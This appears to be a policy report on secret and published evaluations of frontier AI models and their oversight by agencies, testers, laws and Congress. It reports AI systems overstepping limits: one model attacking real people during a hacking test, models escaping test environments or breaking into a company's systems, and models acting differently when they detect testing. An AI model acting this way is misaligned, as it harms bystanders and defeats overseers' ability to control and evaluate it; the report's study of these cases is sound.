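The clearest example of a secret evaluation with a published number concerns nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's models in early 2024. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and did not publish the NNSA's results. The NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information, so even Anthropic didn't have the full results.

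Anthropic later told WIRED that it had put a version of Claude in a Top Secret environment, where the NNSA could test whether the model created or worsened nuclear risks. Officials could ask questions that draw on real weapons knowledge. Much of that knowledge is Restricted Data, so the questions and answers could not leave the network unless the Energy Department allowed it.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a product of this work, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and benign. It should flag someone asking how to build a weapon but not a student asking how a reactor works. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier. The list is controlled but not classified, so Anthropic engineers without security clearances could work with it.

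Anthropic then tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, so it did not have to share users' conversations with the government. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96%.

If those figures come from the same test, they reveal something about it. The only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

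1 − 0.052h = 0.96, so h ≈ 0.77

Roughly three quarters of the test prompts were therefore harmful. In ordinary use almost none are, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than it did in the test. If the test had 300 prompts, about 70 were harmless, and flagging none of those 70 is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 4%, at the 95% confidence level. A 4% rate would produce about 40,000 false alarms in a million ordinary conversations. The actual rate could also be close to zero, and the published figures aren't enough to tell.

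Anthropic reported that, in early use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, when many users were asking about nuclear issues in the news. Anthropic recognised that they were harmless by using a second step, which summarises groups of flagged conversations. It also reported that the classifier had caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

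Outsiders can't reproduce any of these figures because they don't have the classifier, the artificial prompts or the NNSA's list. A physicist could write new prompts from open literature, but the score would be for a different test. The physicist also couldn't find out whether the prompts resembled the dangerous ones, because people with access to Restricted Data aren't allowed to say. Other developers are in a better position than academics because Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

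Even a perfect replication of the 96% figure would show only how well a filter sorts conversations. It wouldn't answer the main question, which the NNSA tested in secret: whether Claude could help someone who got past the filter. The contents list of Anthropic's September 2026 card includes chemical and biological risks but has no heading for nuclear ones.

### What Britain publishes

AISI also withholds some results. In early 2024, the institute said in its approach to evaluations that it would release a selection of its results and leave out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also said it would keep details of its methods confidential so that developers could not game the tests. When it released its first results that May, it did not name the five models it had tested.

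It has since become more open about individual models. On December 1, 2026, it published AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports how three OpenAI models did on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In many hacking tests, the designers plant a weakness, so a way in is certain to exist. Zero Energy had no planted route and went through a security review, so the models had to find unintended flaws.

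AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Result | Median cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Completed all 12 runs | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Completed 11 runs; an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | Not given |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, at the 95% confidence level. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs used the same one.

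The institute also disclosed the test's limits. The network was smaller than a typical company's, had no internet connection, and had no security staff on duty to notice an attack. An early configuration error gave the models access to some internal resources that AISI had meant to block, although neither Astra model obtained login credentials this way. Readers can use these details to decide how much to discount the result.

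OpenAI had already concluded that both Astra models met its Critical threshold for hacking, which it defines as turning high-level objectives into novel, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The British results were consistent with that assessment. Because OpenAI publishes its definition, outsiders can compare it with the test and judge whether the label fits. They can't do this with the NSA's secret threshold for covered frontier models.

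The publication also had a practical use. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI had consulted when it built the network, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. But the warning came two weeks after OpenAI had released the model, too late to inform a debate about whether to release it.

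AISI has also published an account of an awkward incident from its own testing. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes how the situation was recreated in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often.

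That finding matters to anyone who relies on published tests, because evaluators sometimes dismiss bad behaviour when a model appears to think the situation isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. The institute's decision to publish the episode suggests that it doesn't release only flattering work.

But Britain can't fully replace an American source. Developers can refuse to give AISI access to their models before release. In September, Anthropic reportedly left the institute out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The card for Mythos 5.2, two months later, has a section on AISI's testing, so the two seem to have resumed cooperation. The institute also chooses which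 results to release, so readers can't tell which are missing.

### Independent testers

Private testers sometimes find things that a developer missed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, described one such case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received access to the model on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later.

In one test, SecureBio asks a model to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and runs separate filters that block harmful exchanges. With the biological filters off, earlier unreleased models had refused every request on this test, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. In versions with the full public safeguards, the filters had blocked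 the requests throughout. SecureBio still considered the early version's low refusal rate important, because attackers may get past the filters and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted users.

OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its account on December 2. The gap had been closed by then, so the account was of little use to attackers. Readers learned from it that the first version had a serious fault and that an outsider had found it.

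SecureBio also reports human experts' scores, which makes the model's scores easier to interpret. On a virology test, the early version correctly answered about 61% of the questions it didn't refuse, against 21.6% for human experts. The model scored lower than its predecessor on some other tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability. SecureBio's work is independent in that it chose its own methods, though OpenAI suggested how to draw out the model's best performance. But SecureBio can't test a model before release unless OpenAI agrees.

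Outside estimates can support a disagreement with a developer. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cited this estimate when objecting to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. Without it, the objection would have rested mostly on Anthropic's own data.

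DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, is the closest thing to a recent contribution from the American government. Scale meant it to measure how much a model helps a novice. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. FedScoop reported that Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models and experts also differed considerably in how severe they judged questions to be.

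The finding about refusals is useful to anyone designing safeguards. The accuracy figures are harder to use because a score on chemistry questions doesn't show how much a model helps a novice. To measure that, a tester has to compare novices with and without the model. Outsiders also can't rerun the private benchmark on a new model. Scale has a possible conflict of interest too, since Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. Scale's policy head hoped the project would be a "blueprint" for testing in other subjects, but would not give details of any further work with CAISI.

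### Disclosure laws and their redactions

The law now requires some developers to publish safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent to which they used outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Hochul and legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law, but the table shows the redaction rules the legislature first passed. In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

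| Rules | What developers may leave out in public | What officials can see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from models that developers use internally |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025 text) | Trade secrets, private data, details that endanger public safety, and information that other laws control | The safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires |
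| EU code of practice | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The full report on each model, except what national security law requires the developer to remove |

California's rule on explaining redactions may be the most useful part of the state's law for outsiders. A developer that redacts information must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the original for five years. A company that left out the result of a classified federal test might therefore have to say that it had removed something for national security reasons. Readers would then know that the omission was deliberate. The company could avoid even that disclosure by arguing that acknowledging the test would reveal too much.

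Nobody outside the company routinely checks whether a redaction is justified. A FOIA requester can sue over a redaction, and a judge can read the unredacted document, but under SB 53 only California's attorney general can go to court, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers' incident reports to the state's emergency services office are exempt from its public records law, though the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

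The New York and EU rules both give officials more information than the public, but both make an exception for secrecy law. A classified American result could therefore stay hidden from state and European officials too. None of the three sets of rules requires a federal agency to publish anything.

Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for the California and EU rules and publishes a separate account of catastrophic risks. The public version of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is redacted. The report includes a section on the scope of the redactions and refers to one model only as "Model 2". Readers get the company's account of a model they may not be able to identify, but this is more than a card published only at release would give them.

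### What academics lose

Science relies on other people repeating a result. To repeat most frontier evaluations, an academic would need the test items, the same version of the model and a similar budget. The budget is becoming less of an obstacle, since a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost less than $200. The same version of the model is harder to get, because AISI used one with its cyber safeguards disabled and SecureBio tested an unreleased variant with no biological safeguards.

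Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for a less restricted model, Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This might suit a hospital laboratory or a security firm, but it is less clear that a political scientist could get access to check a government's claim about the model's hacking ability. Mythos also still has some safeguards, so a researcher's scores might not match the government's.

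Classified work excludes more people, because normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance. That rules out many researchers at American universities and almost everyone elsewhere. A clearance also limits what its holder can later publish, a serious drawback for someone whose career depends on papers. In a June article in Tech Policy Press, Merve Hickok suggested that even the developers' own staff might not learn how their models had scored if they lacked clearance.

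In June, the Commerce Department's restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 made nationality a barrier to unclassified research too. People in Norway could not use the models to check claims in their system card, which the Norwegian research institute Simula was then reviewing. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how far readers could verify them. (CAISS is separate from the American CAISI.)

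Academics have also lost a shared baseline, in which one tester scores several models under the same conditions. CAISI's reports provided this when they compared Chinese models with American ones. Developers' cards are a poor substitute, because the scores in them can come from different testers. Anthropic says it generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies' own results or from public leaderboards, though it ran some tests itself. Differences in testing effort, such as the different token budgets AISI tried, can then look like differences in ability.

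SecureBio partly fills the gap in biology by running its tests on models from several developers and posting the scores on a public dashboard. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score about the same on its virology test. Jake Taylor, who was responsible for setting up CAISI, argued in August that the government should build public, standardised testing tools. Taylor thought trusted, independent standards mattered more than the risk of showing them to adversaries. That seems right for methods and scoring, but publishing test items that contain dangerous details would be much harder to defend.

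### What journalists can't check

Journalists have uncovered much of what the public knows about the voluntary framework by talking to people briefed on the meetings. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, described the limits of this method in a sworn statement for the Protect Democracy lawsuit, *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026).

Without the text, reporters can't compare officials' statements about the framework with what it contains, or tell readers which companies take part and on what terms. If a company declines to answer a question because the framework is confidential, reporters can't check whether the framework requires the company to stay silent. Their sources also take a risk by describing documents they are supposed to keep private. According to Hendrix, the site had covered classified programmes before, but never a non-classified regulatory system whose details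 only a few private parties knew.

Hendrix also wants to investigate whether government insiders or donors have received favourable access to the framework. The statement doesn't allege that they have, "only that as matters stand, journalism cannot determine whether it has". A list of participants and the criteria for choosing them would be a starting point. Even a complete list couldn't prove favouritism, but reporters could compare it with the criteria and ask why a firm that seemed to qualify was missing.

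As an editor, Hendrix has an interest in getting documents, and gave the statement, unpaid, to support one side of the case. But the central claim is easy to confirm, because the government later withheld all 30 records it found. Hendrix also warned that reporting on GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, would be most useful before September 30, when the law on sharing cyber-threat information was due to expire and Congress would have to decide whether to renew it. The government issued its refusal on October 30, a month after that date.

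## What can legislators learn, and what can they do with it?

Members of Congress can see classified information without a security clearance, and they control the budgets of the agencies that produce it. This should make them much better able than a journalist or a FOIA requester to check a secret AI test, but few seem to know how the government judges frontier models. In August 2026, five Democratic senators, including the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had to ask the administration for its standards in an open letter (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

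### Three levels of access

Legislators' access to classified information depends mostly on their committee seats. The intelligence and armed services committees of both chambers oversee the NSA, hold regular classified briefings, and employ staff with clearances. Other members of Congress can attend briefings that the administration offers to a whole chamber. They can also ask to read particular documents, but the holder may refuse. Holding office does not in itself give state legislators access. A 2010 order by President Obama lets governors see classified information without a background investigation, but it does not extend this to state legislators.

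| Position | Classified material they can see | Who can help them | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the intelligence and armed services committees | Regular briefings and documents on the agencies they oversee | Cleared committee staff | Subpoenas and limits on budgets, if a majority agrees |
| Other members of Congress | Briefings for the whole chamber; some documents on request | Few cleared aides | Letters, bills and votes |
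| State legislators | Usually none | Usually nobody with a clearance | Laws that apply to developers |

Executive Order 14409 changed which members of Congress can check the tests. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee oversee NIST, which includes CAISI. When the President gave the classified benchmark and its threshold to the NSA, he moved oversight of that work toward the intelligence and armed services committees. The members who know most about technical standards may now be among those least able to see how the government applies them.

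A White House official had apparently described the voluntary framework as unclassified, so legislators shouldn't have needed particular committee seats to learn about it. But Axios reported that policymakers outside the process would be left guessing too.

### Inside a classified briefing

At a classified briefing, members leave their phones outside a secure room. Agency officials give a presentation, answer questions for perhaps an hour, and take their documents away. Members can usually write notes, but the notes stay in a safe. Afterwards, members may not discuss what they heard with an uncleared aide, an outside expert or a constituent.

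Legislators have few aides who are cleared to help them with classified information. Since 2021, each senator has been allowed one personal aide with access to the most sensitive intelligence, while personal aides in the House normally can't get that access. Committee staff can, but they work for the committee's leaders and cover many subjects besides AI.

Legislators are at a serious disadvantage in judging AI tests. A senator who hears that no model has crossed the threshold would need to ask how many attempts were made, how much computing power was allowed, and whether the threshold had recently changed. Few politicians would think of those questions unaided, and an adviser who could suggest them would need a security clearance and some experience of testing models.

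A member who does learn something alarming can't easily use it in public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He could not say what the interpretation was, so he couldn't build a majority against it. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended the programme two years later.

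The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers aloud at a subcommittee meeting and put them in its record. A member who did this today could still lose a committee seat or face expulsion. Either intelligence committee can also vote to release classified information, and if the President objects, the full chamber decides. In 2018 the House committee used its procedure, with the President's approval, to release a memo criticising the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. The procedure is little help to a minority, and so far the minority has worried about AI testing more than the majority has.

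### What Congress has asked for

Republicans were among the first to object. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on June 26, less than three weeks after the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. Budd supported the NSA's role and argued that CAISI's reports helped outside researchers and steered American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The headline of *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, 2026) is firmer than the letter, which asks for publication only "to the extent possible" and sets no deadline. In July, CAISI published two reports on Chinese models, the kind of report Budd had praised most, but nothing public shows that his letter prompted them.

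The five senators asked for more in their letter of August 3. They put nine questions to the White House and the State, Treasury and Commerce Departments, including:

- what standards officials use to decide that a model is a security risk
- which legal authorities they rely on
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how a company can rebut a finding or appeal
- how officials record any changes to a model that they ask for informally.

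The signatories wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". This format is sensible because it lets officials keep the threshold secret while disclosing the procedure. The signatories also had better access than most. Mark Warner is vice chair of the intelligence committee, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the letter, sits on both the intelligence and armed services committees, according to her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They may have already known some of the answers and wanted them on the public record, but their questions about which agency does what suggest that they had not received a full account.

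Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to justify blocking CAISI's reports and to explain why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies (Khanna, 2026). Much of the letter focuses on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study these and publish the results "as appropriate", but it had reportedly dropped the subject from its latest evaluations. CAISI had still published some work, and Khanna cites the joint British and American report on Kimi K3.

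Other members asked for briefings. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, was concerned about models that companies use internally and never release. In a letter, he asked the Treasury how well companies protect these models from theft and requested a staff-level briefing within 60 days (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). In September, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests powerful models, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026).

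Neither briefing is known to have taken place. Committees don't always announce the subject of a closed meeting, so some members may have heard more than the public record shows. The best-documented briefing of the period was to come from outside experts rather than the government. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senator arranged a private, bipartisan session for September 16. The speakers were to include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Such experts can explain what models can do but can't tell senators what the NSA has found.

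Democrats again pressed the White House about the framework in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Republicans also wanted more oversight. Senator Todd Young warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Mike Rounds, who chairs the Senate's armed services subcommittee on cybersecurity, joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

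Companies have answered Congress more readily than the Commerce Department has. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments. Both companies had replied by September 2, but Casar called both replies "insufficient" in letters described in his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Neither company had released its logs, and Anthropic had not said how often in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised limits. Casar's complaint was about the companies, not the government's framework. His office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026) also calls for their chief executives to testify under oath in open hearings, and members could freely quote that testimony.

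Commerce's record is worse. In October Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) doesn't mention CAISI, so it is evidence of how the department treats her committee generally. That record makes the lack of a known answer on CAISI less surprising and suggests that classification isn't the main obstacle.

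### When the executive branch has to answer

Most of these letters had no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority usually controls that power. In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that individual members, including a committee's senior minority member, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee delegates it to them. Agencies may still choose to answer individual members. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't authorise agencies to withhold anything from Congress, but agencies read that provision as covering committees and treat an individual member much like any other requester.

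The National Security Act requires the President to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities. It isn't obvious whether this duty covers the classified benchmark. The NSA is an intelligence agency, but testing an American company's model on simulated networks is closer to its other job, defending government systems. The duty would apply more clearly if the agency built its tests from intercepted foreign hacking tools or wanted to use a model in its own operations. The committees could also require reports on the benchmark in the annual bill that authorises intelligence spending. The frontier-model clauses in Executive Order 14409 don't seem to create any separate duty to report to Congress.

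Congress has a stronger claim to know about the June letter that took two Anthropic models offline. The five senators argued that Commerce should keep Congress fully informed because it was using power delegated by Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives that argument some legal support. Commerce must report to Congress on its export controls by the end of each December, covering the previous fiscal year, so the report due this month should cover June. The Act also entitles the chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction to information that Commerce obtained under it. That could include what the department learned from companies about the alleged jailbreak, though perhaps not its own reasoning.

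The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees have primary jurisdiction over export controls, but their senior Democrats wrote none of the letters described above. A request from either of them would be harder for Commerce to ignore.

### Bills to put testing into law

Congress could end much of the uncertainty by writing the testing rules itself. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill requiring advanced models to be tested in the Energy Department. In August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote on another proposal, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But in mid-September Congress had no consensus and the President opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*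 (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that the House was about to leave until early November.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. The other two are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

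A testing law would give developers clearer rules and courts something to enforce. The public wouldn't necessarily learn more, because a regulator with new powers could keep its results as private as CAISI does now. For outsiders, the most important clauses would be those covering what the regulator must publish, what it must report to Congress, and who decides on exceptions.

### California's problem

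State legislators get no classified briefings, but some are writing laws on the same subjects as the federal framework. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, explained the difficulty in a sworn statement for the Protect Democracy lawsuit. He was then supporting SB 813, a bill to create a state AI standards commission that would designate independent organisations to check AI systems against safety standards. Participation would be voluntary for developers, as it is under the federal framework.

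Becker (2026) wrote in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* that these organisations might set standards for cybersecurity, models' autonomy and their ability to copy themselves out of a company's control. The federal framework reportedly covers some of the same subjects. Legislators had to decide whether to copy the federal rules, add to them or depart from them, but Becker wrote that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". He also said he could not tell constituents whether another sudden shutdown might happen, or on what criteria. The company had received about 90 minutes' notice of the June shutdown.

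Becker was not paid for the statement but gave it in support of one side of a lawsuit, and its claim of urgency needs checking. Becker signed it on August 30, and Protect Democracy filed it on September 1. California's constitution stops legislators from passing most bills after August 31 in an even-numbered year, so by the filing date no court order could have informed the votes on SB 813. The timing does support Becker's complaint that FOIA is too slow. The ordinary deadline for answering Protect Democracy's August request was September 4, so an agency could have met it and still answered too late for the votes.

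Becker also worried that federal officials might claim that national policy overrides state AI laws. The missing text probably matters less to this concern than it seems to, because a voluntary framework under an executive order doesn't normally override state law, whatever its terms. That takes a federal statute or a regulation with the force of law. Seeing the framework would mainly have helped legislators avoid giving developers procedures incompatible with the federal ones. They needed the definitions and terms of participation to do that, not the classified threshold.

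States have found two partial substitutes for information from federal agencies, though neither gives them the results of federal tests. California's SB 53 requires developers to give information directly to state officials. Democratic legislators from several states also exchange bill language and notes on industry lobbying in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

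### The Iraq estimate that few senators read

Legislators don't always read the secret documents they have access to. In autumn 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war with Iraq, senators had asked the intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, or joint judgement, on the country's weapons. The agencies completed a classified text of about 90 pages on October 1, and members could read it in a secure room before the vote ten days later. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary.

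The public could read a white paper that the CIA released on October 4. The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared it with the classified text and found that the public version sounded far more certain. The classified text said "we judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public text stated as fact that Iraq had continued them. The public text also left out the agencies' admission that they had little specific information on Iraq's chemical stockpile.

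The white paper also left out the names of the agencies that disagreed, so the public couldn't tell that the dissenters were the experts. Energy Department specialists, who knew most about enriching uranium, doubted that some aluminium tubes were meant for that purpose. Air Force analysts, who knew most about drones, doubted that Iraq was building them mainly to deliver biological weapons.

The full text would have shown senators how weak some of the evidence was, though its main conclusions, including that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, were still wrong. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, had read it and voted against the war. He later complained that the public version omitted the dissents, which he had not been free to describe.

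If agencies published unclassified summaries of secret AI tests, a sentence such as "the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk" could hide a small test, a recent change in the threshold or an objection from the team that ran the test. Legislators could notice the omission only if they had made time to read the full report.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter

In July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney and the heads of the CIA and NSA briefed a few members of Congress on a secret programme to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. The members included Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chair of the intelligence committee, the post Warner holds now. Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand the same day that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme, because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and the rules stopped him from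 consulting staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, after the New York Times had revealed the programme.

The letter shows how a briefing can give the executive branch political cover without giving Congress much control. Officials could truthfully say they had informed Congress. Rockefeller knew the programme existed, but he knew too little about its technology or legal basis to challenge it.

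Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, replied in 2005 that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch, and that feigning helplessness isn't one of them. He had a point, since Rockefeller could have pressed for more briefings or tried to block money for the agency. But he would have struggled to win colleagues' votes for either without telling them why.

If officials briefed only a few leaders on AI testing, the same difficulty would arise in a worse form, because a legislator can understand listening to phone calls without any training but needs specialist help to judge whether a hacking test was demanding enough. A rule letting members bring one cleared technical adviser would improve this kind of oversight more than an additional briefing would.

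### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once gave a committee nearly everything that Rockefeller lacked. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the new Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", the phrase that Congress later used for the intelligence committees. The committee had its own cleared staff, and unlike other joint committees, it could send bills directly to both chambers. Many members served for years and became specialists.

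The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used what it knew, sometimes in public. In 1957 it held open hearings on radioactive fallout from weapons tests, where scientists argued about the dangers in front of reporters. It could also be timid. In its early years it chose not to learn how many atomic bombs the country had, because members feared a leak. The fear had some basis. In 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper on the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train. The paper came from a history written by the committee's staff.

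The more lasting criticism was that the committee grew too close to the commission. Both wanted more nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and several influential members came from states with large nuclear facilities. Because nearly all nuclear bills went through the committee, sceptics elsewhere in Congress had little information and few opportunities to use it. By the 1970s, critics of reactor safety thought the committee promoted the industry it was supposed to check. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among several committees.

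A joint committee on AI would face similar pressures. Its members would depend on the NSA and a handful of developers for information, and some would represent places where those companies are major employers. Dividing the work among several committees would reduce those pressures but leave each committee with fewer specialists. A single committee with a strong technical staff and a duty to publish regular findings might limit both problems, since other legislators could at least see when its judgements seemed too lenient.

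### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, explains why AI makes secret national security decisions harder to oversee. The first black box is secrecy, which makes it hard for Congress, the courts and the public to see whether officials are acting lawfully and competently. The second is AI, because even the officials who use a system may not understand why it produced a particular result. A congressional committee with access to the classified information may therefore still not get an explanation of that result.

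Deeks is writing about the government's own use of AI, for example in choosing military targets or analysing intelligence, and the argument applies less well to the testing of commercial models. An evaluation measures what a model does, so a legislator can judge the result without knowing how the model works. If a model breached 11 of 20 networks, the reason may not matter much. But models may behave differently when they detect a test, so if a senator asks whether the NSA's score reflects a model's real behaviour, the agency might not know.

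Secret oversight can still be useful, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA detention and interrogation shows. Its staff went through more than six million pages of classified records and concluded that the agency had misled Congress and the White House about how well its methods worked. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in 2014. The staff succeeded because they had the original records, enough time and the expertise to compare the agency's claims with its own files. But they took more than five years, and the programme had ended before they finished.

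In a 2023 Lawfare article, Deeks proposed a faster approach. She suggested that Congress consider regulating high-risk national security AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, for which the President must approve each operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees. Applied to frontier models, such a rule could require the NSA to notify the committees whenever it finds that a model is above the threshold or changes the threshold. The notices could stay classified. Committee staff could compare successive models, and they would know about a dangerous result before the model's release, while Congress could still act.

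## What did nuclear secrecy cost outside scrutiny?

Besides bomb designs, US officials during the Cold War withheld from the public what they knew about radioactive fallout, reactor accidents and experiments on hospital patients. In the best-known cases, outsiders found out between about a year and nearly half a century later. Officials had classified some of this information, but withheld much of the rest without using any secrecy law.

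### Why weapons information became secret from birth

Physicists began restricting nuclear information before the government did. In early 1939, weeks after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, the refugee physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back papers on fission so that Nazi Germany could not use them. The French did not agree, and the effort failed that year. By June 1940 American scientists had set up their own committee to review fission papers before publication. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that the government had not urged them to do so.

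After the war, Congress first considered a narrow law. Senator Brien McMahon's draft of December 1945 left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. But legislators couldn't find a workable line between the two, because weapons, nuclear power and basic physics drew on the same facts. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada then made them more cautious. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 classed nearly all nuclear information as Restricted Data.

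The law made this information secret from the moment it was created because legislators feared that a new discovery might be immediately dangerous and could spread before an official noticed and classified it. Congress covered private discoveries for the same reason. Quist points out the odd result that a person without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it.

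The definition also did not distinguish between how a bomb works and what it does to people downwind, so both could count as data on the use of atomic weapons.

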